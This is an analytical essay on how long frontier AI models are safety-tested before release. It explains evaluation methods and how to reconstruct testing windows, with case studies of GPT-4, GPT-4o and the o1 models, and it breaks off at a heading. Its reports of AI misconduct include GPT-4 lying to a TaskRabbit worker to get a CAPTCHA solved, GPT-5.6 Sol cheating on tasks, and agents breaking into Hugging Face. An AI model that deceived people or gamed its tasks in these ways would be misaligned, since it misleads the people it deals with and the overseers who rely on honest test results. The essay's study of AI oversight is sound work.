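# Testing Time Before AI Model Releases as a Warning Sign

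## What testing before release involves and who does it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before it is released to the public, staff at the company that trained it (the developer) test it for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. They also look for bad behaviour, including lying and carrying out tasks that nobody assigned. Organisations outside the company, known as external evaluators, often run their own tests. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that its work with external evaluators began with the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

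The length of this testing became disputed after the press reported in 2024 and 2025 that it had shrunk from months to days. Some readers took this as a sign of a weakening safety culture. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what the testers do in that time.

### From training to release

Development starts with the main training run, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data to predict text. At this stage the model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems in steps, use software tools and refuse certain requests. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and several may become candidates for release. Checkpoints differ somewhat in ability and behaviour, so a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint tested.

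Internal testing runs alongside the later stages of training. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests. This cycle complicates the schedule, because fixing a problem found late produces a new checkpoint, and someone has to decide how many of the earlier tests to repeat on it.

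Outside evaluators usually come in towards the end. OpenAI says it gives them early checkpoints. But *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, itself an outside evaluator, says that until recently outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Both accounts can be true of different releases, or even of the same one, since a checkpoint can be "early" and still arrive a few days before launch. Dates are needed to tell how early the evaluators got access.

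For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before it answers). Versions with fewer safeguards matter because evaluators can otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to some questions about risk. In return, the nonprofit worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published post.

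The results then go to the people who decide whether to release the model. Each large developer has published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisory group may also ask for further evaluation, so the framework at least allows for a delay. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that the group had reviewed the results and found that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any risk area the framework tracks.

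At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which some developers call a model card, describing the model's tests and safeguards. For most outsiders it is the main record of the testing process, and NPR notes that it can give little detail about how the testers reached their results.

### What the tests are and how long they take

The quickest kind of test is an automated question set. DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI and the US government's testing centre, has 600 expert-compiled chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale has run about 30 frontier models through it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Such a test takes a long time to write, but running it on a new model takes hours, because a computer can send the questions in parallel and often mark the answers too.

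Agent tasks take longer. The model gets a computer and a job, such as repairing a program or breaking into a protected network, and works through many steps without help. A single attempt can last hours. The evaluator also has to build or adapt a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and tracks its progress. Afterward, the evaluator reads through the attempts to see whether failures came from the model or from a broken tool. A few days may be enough if the scaffold already works with the new model, but often it doesn't at first.

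In red-teaming, people attack the model's safeguards, for instance by trying to talk it into giving instructions it should refuse. This takes days or weeks because good attackers learn from each attempt and change their approach. OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming from what it calls subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try their own realistic projects with the model and score how useful it was. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios with a version that would answer any request and judged how much it would help a novice.

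That is an expert's estimate of what a novice could do. To measure this directly, researchers run trials in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. They have to recruit and train the participants, wait while they work, and grade the results, which takes weeks or months. Trials that involve laboratory work take longer.

Outsiders can also review the developer's methods rather than testing the model itself. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it towards dangerous skills to see how bad the worst case might be. Outside reviewers then spent several weeks examining the method and results, and OpenAI says it changed the procedure in response. Few organisations other than the big developers could have repeated the experiment.

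The number of days before a release partly determines which of these tests testers can run. A week is plenty for question sets but tight for agent tasks. A human trial has to start months earlier on an older checkpoint, and somebody then has to argue that its result carries over to the release model.

### Why a hurried test tends to understate ability

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes trying different prompts, supplying better tools and sometimes training the model further on the kind of task being tested. METR (2024) gives several reasons for testing a model with such enhancements instead of unmodified. Employees or people who steal the model may modify it. Even if nobody does, a large public will try many more approaches than a few testers can, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting may achieve. The developer may also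 have adjusted the model so that it fails the evaluator's particular tasks.

Too little elicitation mostly makes a model look less capable than it is. A success without cheating proves that the model can do a task, but the model may also be able to do tasks that it failed on every attempt. If a model succeeds at a hacking task once in twenty attempts on average, an evaluator with time for ten attempts has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of seeing only failures. With sixty attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Both figures hold only if the scaffold works and the prompt is good, which are the things a team in a hurry has least time to check.

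*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators can do in different amounts of time. With one to three weeks, they can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually cannot design new tests, build special scaffolds or re-run tests that went wrong. Longer access makes all three possible. It also helps testers avoid overrating a model's abilities, because they can repeat a surprising result before they report it. The paper bases these claims on reasoning about testing practice, not on an experiment in which two teams tested one model for different periods. It also assumes a constant number of staff, so that more weeks mean more hours of expert work.

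OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes this passage to criticize the company, arguing that a lower bound is inadequate when a decision depends on how dangerous a model could be at most. It proposes adding a safety margin to the measured result to estimate what better elicitation would have found. I think this implies that the margin should be larger when testing is more hurried.

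### Who does the testing

The most relevant developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind. Among the nonprofit and private evaluators, METR tests models on long tasks done without human help, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. SecureBio tests models for knowledge of biology that could help someone create a pathogen. Irregular has assessed OpenAI's models for offensive hacking skills.

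Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets them before release under voluntary agreements with the large developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates to August 2024. The new agreements brought the number of developers to five, by The Decoder's count. The centre has since become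 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but NIST still describes its agreements with developers as voluntary.

Outside testing has mostly been voluntary, with developers deciding whether an outsider sees a model, which version, and for how long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said in the same report that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Even a government institute's access can be uncertain. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers pending an American review. The following month, a British minister confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's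 Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Governments have begun to write down what they expect, including minimum testing periods, though in the United States it is not clear what is requested and what is required. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing new models a "de facto" licensing system.

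Evaluators also need information about the model and deep enough access to it, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately from time. Access ranges from sending questions and reading replies ("black-box") to inspecting and altering the model's internal workings ("white-box"). Deeper access helps little if a team lacks the time to use it, but a month of questioning a heavily safeguarded public version could also teach evaluators less than a week with the safeguards off.

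Some AI companies have started to give outside testers more than a short visit at the end of development. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access, as Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under its agreement, Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. That is much more than a fortnight with a finished model, but the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

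### The case for testing time as a warning sign

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the harm it is meant to warn of. Accidents cannot serve as one because they are counted only after the damage is done. Safety culture would be the ideal thing to watch, but outsiders cannot attend the meetings where a company weighs a worrying result against a launch date.

Outsiders can sometimes calculate the access window, the time from an evaluator's first access to a model until its public release. The release date is public, and evaluators or developers may disclose when a test began. The access window is a crude measure, but it is available for some releases, and readers can understand it without expertise in biology or hacking.

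Testing time reflects choices by the developer's management, whereas a test score depends on the model. Management sets the release date and decides when evaluators get access. Even if training overruns through nobody's fault, management can still delay the launch or shorten the testing.

Commercial pressure falls on testing because it comes near the end of development. Short testing windows help developers meet their deadlines, as Charnock and colleagues observe, while longer ones take up staff and may delay a release. A developer that cuts a week of testing immediately gains a week on its competitors. It also becomes somewhat more likely to miss a problem, but this usually won't show on launch day or for a long time after. If commercial pressure were making a company less cautious, one would therefore expect shorter testing to be one of the early signs, before anything had gone wrong.

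This argument is based on incentives, and testing time could fall for other reasons. OpenAI says it has built a growing set of automated tests because it now improves its models more often, and better tools could shorten testing without making it less careful. A long testing window also wouldn't catch everything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

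## How to reconstruct testing days from public documents

Developers do not report testing time in any standard form, and Charnock and colleagues write of a "problem of inconsistent reporting". Anyone who wants to compare two releases has to calculate the number of testing days from dates scattered across system cards, evaluators' reports and news stories. Choosing the start and end dates takes care, because people use "testing time" for at least four different periods.

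### Four durations

Each duration is a later date minus an earlier one.

| Duration | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Access window | The evaluator first gets access to the model | The developer releases the model to the public |
| Active testing time | The evaluator begins its tests | The evaluator finishes its tests |
| Internal testing period | The developer's staff run their first safety test on the model | They run their last one before release |
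| Final-version time | The developer fixes the version it will release | The developer releases that version |

Active testing time covers only the days on which the evaluator worked on the tests. Evaluators rarely publish daily logs, so the time from their first to their last day of testing has to serve as an upper limit. If the first day of testing is missing, the date of first access can replace it, though this may raise the limit a little.

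The access window, from first access to launch, is usually longer than the time spent testing. An evaluator may need a day or two to get the model working with its software, and it has to finish before launch for its findings to appear in the system card. Michael Chen (miclchen) warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that access seven days before a launch doesn't mean seven days of evaluation. Access can also end before launch. Chen quotes OpenAI's statement that METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 "for 7 days". METR could therefore have tested that checkpoint for at most seven days, but the statement doesn't say when those days began, so the access window may have been longer.

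The internal testing period is the hardest to determine. Developers test checkpoints throughout training, so the start date depends on how early a checkpoint counts as the same model. In its system card for the o1 models, OpenAI (2024) writes that it tested for dangerous capabilities throughout training and development, with "a final sweep" before launch, but it gives no dates for either. An employee who counted all of this testing could truthfully give a much longer figure than a colleague who counted only the final sweep.

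Final-version time limits how long anyone can have tested the model that the public gets. If an evaluator first gets access on day A, and the developer fixes the final version on day F and releases it on day R, the evaluator can have tested the released version for at most R − F days, however large R − A is. For example, if access began 30 days before release and the developer fixed the final version 10 days before release, the evaluator could test only earlier checkpoints for the first 20 days. Charnock and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of long access windows, because a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the released version.

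Working days also need to be distinguished from calendar days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names twenty business days as appropriate for most tests, and that is four calendar weeks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Chen lists "3 working days" for one government institute and "a one-week window" for another. Three working days can span five calendar days if a weekend falls in the middle, so the two periods may be closer in length than they look.

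The total also depends on whether the first day counts. From 2 to 9 April is seven days by subtraction and eight if both ends count. Either rule works if used consistently, but subtraction is probably safer, because sources rarely give the hour access began, and an evaluator who gets a model at five in the afternoon has little time to test it that day. A count of working days should then leave out the first day too.

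### Collecting the dates

The following procedure works for any release:

1. Collect every date that anyone has given for first access, the start and end of tests, the fixing of the final version, and the release. Keep the wording of the event. OpenAI wrote that it "began recruiting" outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, and an expert can agree to test a model some time before getting it.
2. Record who stated each date and where they got it. If three documents repeat one sentence, they are one source.
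3. Mark each duration as stated or inferred. A duration is inferred when someone has calculated it from an access date in one document and a launch date in another, even if the arithmetic is trivial.
4. If the wording is vague, write down the lowest and highest number of days it allows.
5. Note which checkpoint the evaluator tested, and whether it was the one the developer released.
6. If nobody has disclosed a date, leave the entry blank.

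The fourth step needs some judgement. According to Chen's list, Google wrote that outside groups had a February 2024 checkpoint of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model "for a number of weeks", which implies at least 14 days. Chen also dates the model's release to February 2024. If both dates are right, the groups had this checkpoint for at most 28 days before the release, and perhaps for much less, with the rest of their access coming after it. Recording the testing time as "about a month" would therefore be a guess.

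Round numbers need the same treatment even when they sound exact. METR said its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took "two weeks". Chen dates METR's access to a first checkpoint to 4 November 2025 and its preliminary findings to 14 November, which is 10 days. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the published report with the date 19 November, which is 15 days after first access. An accurate entry would be 10 to 15 days, with "two weeks" beside it as the stated figure.

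The same evaluation illustrates the fifth step. METR read failed attempts to check whether faulty tasks had lowered the model's score, but those attempts came from an earlier checkpoint than the one used for the main results. One report can therefore use several versions of a model, each of which the evaluator had for a different number of days.

### Which sources to trust

When sources disagree, the evaluator's own dated report should usually take precedence. The evaluator knows when its testing started and stopped, and it has less reason than the developer to make the testing look thorough, although it does want the developer to invite it back.

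These reports are not fully independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR explains that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. If a developer considers its schedule confidential, an evaluator may know the testing dates but be unable to publish them.

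The system card is the second-best source for the evaluator's dates, but the best available for some other dates, since only the developer knows when it fixed the final version or ran its internal tests. However, the company writes the card for launch day and decides what to include. Even the two best kinds of source can conflict. For OpenAI's o3, the system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks.

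Named officials come third. They can be asked to explain themselves and have a reputation to lose, but they tend to speak from memory and in general terms. Dave Kasten told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. His remark is useful as a description of common practice, but it isn't about a particular release, so it can't replace a missing figure for one. The notice period may also differ from the time evaluators have access to the model.

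Anonymous sources in the press rank last because readers can't tell what they saw. A tester on one team may know only when that team started. Still, an anonymous account may be the only evidence of internal testing, and discarding it would leave the record to the developer. Such a figure is better kept in a separate column than averaged with documented dates, because averaging one person's "days" with another's "months" gives a number that doesn't describe any actual testing period.

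### A worked example: o1-preview and o1-mini

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. According to METR's report, as quoted by Chen, METR got access to o1-mini on 28 August and to o1-preview on 3 September, and tested them until 9 September. OpenAI gives the same dates in the system card and adds that METR had received a version called o1-preview-early on 26 August.

| Version | First access | Tests ended | Testing time, at most | Working days | Window to 12 September |
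|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview-early | 26 August | 9 September | 14 days | 9 | 17 days |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 9 September | 12 days | 7 | 15 days |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 9 September | 6 days | 4 | 9 days |

The working-day counts exclude the first day, weekends and Labor Day (2 September), an American public holiday. Counting the first day would add one to each row. METR's staff may have worked through the weekends, so the column is only a guide to ordinary office time.

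Both parties state the dates of access and the end of testing, but the durations are inferred. The testing times are upper limits, because neither the quoted passage nor the system card gives the day METR began testing each version. Adding the rows together would overstate the total, because METR handled the three versions in overlapping periods. It had 14 days for all three, from the first access to the last test.

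Six days and nine days are therefore both correct figures for o1-preview, depending on exactly what is counted. For o1-mini, the figures are 12 and 15 days. If a writer compares nine days for o1-preview with six days for a later model, the apparent drop of a third may only reflect a difference in counting.

METR's findings give some idea of what it could do in those days. With a basic scaffold, both o1 models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. METR then adapted the scaffold so that the o1 models advised other models, and these agents did about as well as the best public model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The adapted o1-preview agent made real progress on two of seven hard AI research tasks, although slow responses from OpenAI's servers made the comparison imprecise.

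A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small share of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations. It therefore could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do, and it thought its results underestimated them. A hurried test would be expected to under-elicit in this way, but METR also named extra computing power and further training of the model as ways to get better results, so lack of time may not have been the only cause.

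OpenAI's system card also gives dates for external red-teamers, but they are less exact. These testers had access to various checkpoints from "early August through mid-September". If early August means the first ten days of the month, the window before release was between 33 and 42 days. Mid-September may well fall after the release, so some of the red-teaming may have happened when the model was already public. The dates also describe the whole group, and any one tester may have had access for only a small part of that time.

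Apollo Research tested both models for scheming. OpenAI describes the tests and their results at length but doesn't date them, so that entry stays blank. The entries for OpenAI's internal testing period and the final-version time also stay blank. OpenAI writes that it used a "near-final" o1-preview for its own dangerous-capability tests, so one can't assume that METR's o1-preview was identical to the released model.

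For a single release, a journalist could cite the system card to report that an outside evaluator had six days with o1-preview, and OpenAI could cite the same card to reply that outsiders had tested the o1 models for up to six weeks.

### Chen's public list

Doing this for every release takes a long time, but Chen has already collected much of the information. A copy of his list from June 2026 has 13 entries, some covering two models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Eight entries are for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. Most quote the system card or the evaluator's report, so readers can check them fairly quickly.

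Chen's list began as research by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which he spot-checked and corrected. He says this at the top and asks anyone who needs verified information to go to the original sources. He also warns that he includes only releases with a specific or approximate duration, that these may not be representative, and that the checkpoints evaluators received could differ meaningfully from the public models.

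The day counts don't all use the same method. The count for o1-mini, 28 August to 9 September, is 12 days, which leaves out one of the end dates. The count for SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.5, 2 to 9 April, is 8 days, which includes both. A one-day difference matters little for a two-month window, but it matters more for most of the recent entries, which are about a week long.

A more instructive citation error concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic launched on 29 September 2025. According to a sentence Chen quotes, Apollo Research and UK AISI "received less than a week" to evaluate the model. Chen credits the sentence to the first footnote of "Stein et al.", but the same sentence is the first footnote of the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, none of whom is named Stein. It is unclear how the wrong name got in.

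Charnock and colleagues in turn cite Anthropic. In the section on outside testing in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, UK AISI states that it got access on 22 September, which gives an access window of exactly seven days. UK AISI presumably spent less time than that on active testing, since its findings had to reach Anthropic in time for the system card, so "less than a week" is a fair inference for UK AISI. In the body of their paper, Charnock and colleagues write that the evaluators had "only 1 week of access", which is also right if it refers to the window.

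That section of the system card gives no access date for Apollo Research, though Anthropic writes that both organisations sent their first findings "on fairly short notice". A table built from it should either leave Apollo's entry blank or cite Charnock and colleagues for a claim whose basis is unclear. The checkpoint is also hard to date, because Anthropic calls the versions it shared "late pre-deployment snapshots", while the evaluators' statements a few lines later refer to "an early snapshot". Anthropic says it found no significant differences between these snapshots and the released model in the behaviour under study.

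The list still has some use, and its dates for o1 match the system card exactly. But a reader who found "less than a week" in Chen's list, in the paper and in a later article might count three independent sources, when the claim in two of them came from the third.

### Releases without dates

Releases missing from the list are a bigger problem than errors in it. A release is included only if someone discloses its dates, and the developer largely decides whether that happens.

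METR's reports are an incomplete record of testing. METR lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. There is therefore no METR report from which to take dates for a Google model. Even a report made in partnership doesn't prove that testing took place before release, and its publication date doesn't show when testing ended. METR published its GPT-4o report in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch.

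A detailed report can also omit the testing dates. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR names the versions it received and explains why it could not get a firm measurement. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It would help to know whether METR had a week or a month to investigate, but the report gives neither an access date nor a duration, so the release's entry in the series stays blank.

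Because some testing times are missing, nobody can say whether the known ones are longer or shorter than typical. Developers may publicize long testing periods and keep quiet about short ones, which would make the known figures too high. But evaluators have most reason to mention time when they had too little of it, and reporters have most reason to write about testing when it looks rushed, which would make the known figures too low.

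Changes in disclosure can create an apparent trend in testing time. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, and gives outside evaluators 30 days to test two of them and 10 days to test the other two. In the first year it publishes dates only for the 30-day releases, and in the second only for the 10-day ones. Testing time then appears to fall by two thirds in the public record, although the developer hasn't changed its practice.

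Filling the blanks with extreme values can show how much they matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that four of ten releases have known testing windows averaging 14 days, and that each of the other six had between 0 and 40 days. The true average is then at least (4 × 14 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 5.6 days and at most (4 × 14 + 6 × 40) / 10 = 29.6 days. With real data too, if more than half the entries are missing, we can learn very little about the industry from the average of the rest.

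Comparisons are safer when the developer and evaluator stay the same, as with METR's successive testing windows at OpenAI, although METR's methods and staff have changed and some of these windows are missing. A series should also show how many releases it leaves out, so readers can see whether the developer has become more or less open over the same period.

Better reporting would help more than any method of calculation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to document AI tests, includes a timeline from when a test is run to when its results are released, with the audiences who received them at each stage. It also covers whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions without reporting it, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication. The worry is that unwelcome results go unpublished, which researchers call the file-drawer problem.

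One safeguard the proposal mentions is a hash of a private plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter changes the code. On the day it gets access to a model, an evaluator could also publish the hash of a note recording the date and the checkpoint, then publish the note after the launch. If the note never appeared, outsiders would at least know that a test had begun and that nobody had reported it. The developer would probably have to agree to this in the access contract.

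## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: from six months to one week

Much of the argument that testing time fell from months to days is based on two OpenAI models. The six-month figure comes from GPT-4, which launched on 14 March 2023. GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model that can also listen and speak, launched on 13 May 2024 after one week of tests for catastrophic risks. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things.

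### What OpenAI did in GPT-4's six months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, according to the system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The launch in March 2023 came 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August. OpenAI says it spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". LifeArchitect's page *GPT 4* quotes the same sentence with "eight months". OpenAI may have changed the number between versions of the paper, or someone may have copied it wrongly. August to March touches eight calendar months, so both numbers could come from the same dates.

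Testing was only part of this work. Staff also retrained the model to refuse harmful requests, built classifiers (programs that flag forbidden content), and prepared to monitor users. They alternated between testing and fixing, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the six months went to each.

OpenAI says it waited six months to release GPT-4 not only to find faults but also because it feared the release could speed up a race between AI companies and lower safety standards. It recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate how the launch would affect the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it down. A later model could therefore get less time before release simply because its developer no longer saw any point in delaying.

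More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education tested GPT-4. They tried early versions with few safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development. On questions about weapons, testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Security specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them.

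One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules and checking suppliers. The model used these to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound. Someone had to think of this test, build the tools and get them to work together.

### What METR's predecessor tested

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help, by making money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. That team later became METR, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists the affiliation "METR (Formerly ARC Evals)".

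ARC put GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The tasks ARC tested included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its activity. In the best-known example, the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned in its working text that it should not reveal what it was, then answered that it had a vision impairment.

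ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But it never got the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once (a longer context) and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledges that both improvements are relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks). According to the system card, a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

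OpenAI released GPT-4 with its main outside test of autonomy unfinished, even though critics hold up that release as the careful one. OpenAI doesn't say when ARC's access began or ended, and miclchen found no record of how long any of GPT-4's outside testers had access. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had also given ARC the final model and permission to train it.

Testing of the final version was also short, as far as the dates show. OpenAI writes that its staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. The system card gives no other date for a test of that version, but OpenAI had already tested several similar versions and may have finalized the launch version before the 10th. Someone who wanted to make GPT-4 look rushed could cite OpenAI for "one day of testing, four days before launch".

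### The dangerous capabilities found after two months

A person familiar with GPT-4's testing told the Financial Times that the testers did not find dangerous capabilities until two months into testing. Windows Central repeats the claim, along with the figure of "up to six months" for the whole testing period. The Financial Times article was mainly about the much shorter testing of o3. A team with one week would have stopped long before it found the capabilities that the GPT-4 testers did.

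This is probably the best argument for long testing that GPT-4 offers, because it concerns a discovery and not just a schedule. Its strength depends on why the discovery took two months. If the testers needed that long to learn how the model behaved and where to look for problems, later testers facing a new kind of model would need a similar period. But the delay may have had a more ordinary cause, such as the right specialist joining in the second month or OpenAI supplying a more capable version. In either case, a later team could run the same test on its first day.

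The source was anonymous, and the retelling leaves out both the capabilities and the test that revealed them. OpenAI doesn't date the experts' findings in the system card, so outsiders can't match the claim to any of them. The claim is still useful as testimony that a problem can take months to appear, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Bing users had GPT-4 before the launch

GPT-4 had public users before OpenAI announced it. On launch day, 14 March, GeekWire quoted Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying that anyone who had used the new Bing preview "in the last five weeks", or since 7 February, had already used an early version of GPT-4. A Windows forum's copy of Mehdi's post *Confirmed* has "six weeks", which would move the date to 31 January.

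The preview had a waiting list, so the February users were a limited group, but they were members of the public, not testers working for OpenAI. On 16 March, two days after the GPT-4 launch, Morris (2023) reported in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* that Microsoft had cut the wait to almost nothing. GeekWire noted that the new Bing sometimes got into disputes with users, and that Microsoft had tried to curb this.

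If Bing's launch on 7 February counts as the release, the time from the end of training falls to between 160 and 190 days. That is still roughly five to six months, so the headline figure holds, but the five weeks before GPT-4's own launch then come after the release. The OpenAI staff test with a known date, which used the launch version, took place more than a month after an earlier version had gone into a public product. It isn't clear whether the outside experts ever saw the version that Microsoft used.

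### GPT-4o: one week, and a party

The "one week" figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report (reprinted in the Sun Journal). Three people familiar with the matter said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The protocol came from the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply it. The testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

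Before the tests began, OpenAI invited its staff to a party to celebrate the product. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The Post wrote that many employees were dismayed, although they expected the model to pass.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed to the newspaper that the evaluations had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He also said that the team was rethinking its whole approach and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the remarks the Post published, she did not dispute the one-week testing period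 or the party.

The critics and the company's defender agree on how long the tests lasted, so the figure is unusually well established for one from anonymous sources. They disagree about whether a week was enough. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* add little support because both retell the Post's account.

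The preparedness representative said that in April, knowing time would be short, he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team started dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could begin testing "the moment we have the model". It also booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

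These details make the week look less careless, because a team that has rehearsed its tests, booked its evaluators and examined an earlier version can do more in seven days than one that starts from nothing. The launch date was already fixed and the team seems to have been waiting for the model, so the tests had to fit into the week that was left.

The fallback plan is harder to judge. It gave OpenAI a way to respond to a bad result, but OpenAI would then have launched an earlier version, apparently on the same date. A developer that keeps its launch date whatever the tests find has less reason to allow more time for testing. If the earlier version had shared the fault, the plan would not have helped, and OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch after already arranging the party.

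By the time the Post published its story, OpenAI had promised to allow more time for testing. On 21 May 2024, eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) wrote that as it moved towards its next frontier model it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". Held told the Post that the company had committed to this. The promise is more consistent with the representative's account than with a claim that nothing had gone wrong.

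The Post also cites two former employees, but their remarks are less informative about this particular week. William Saunders, a research engineer who spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had co-led a different team, which worked on the long-term risks of far more advanced AI.

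### How the same release gives ten weeks

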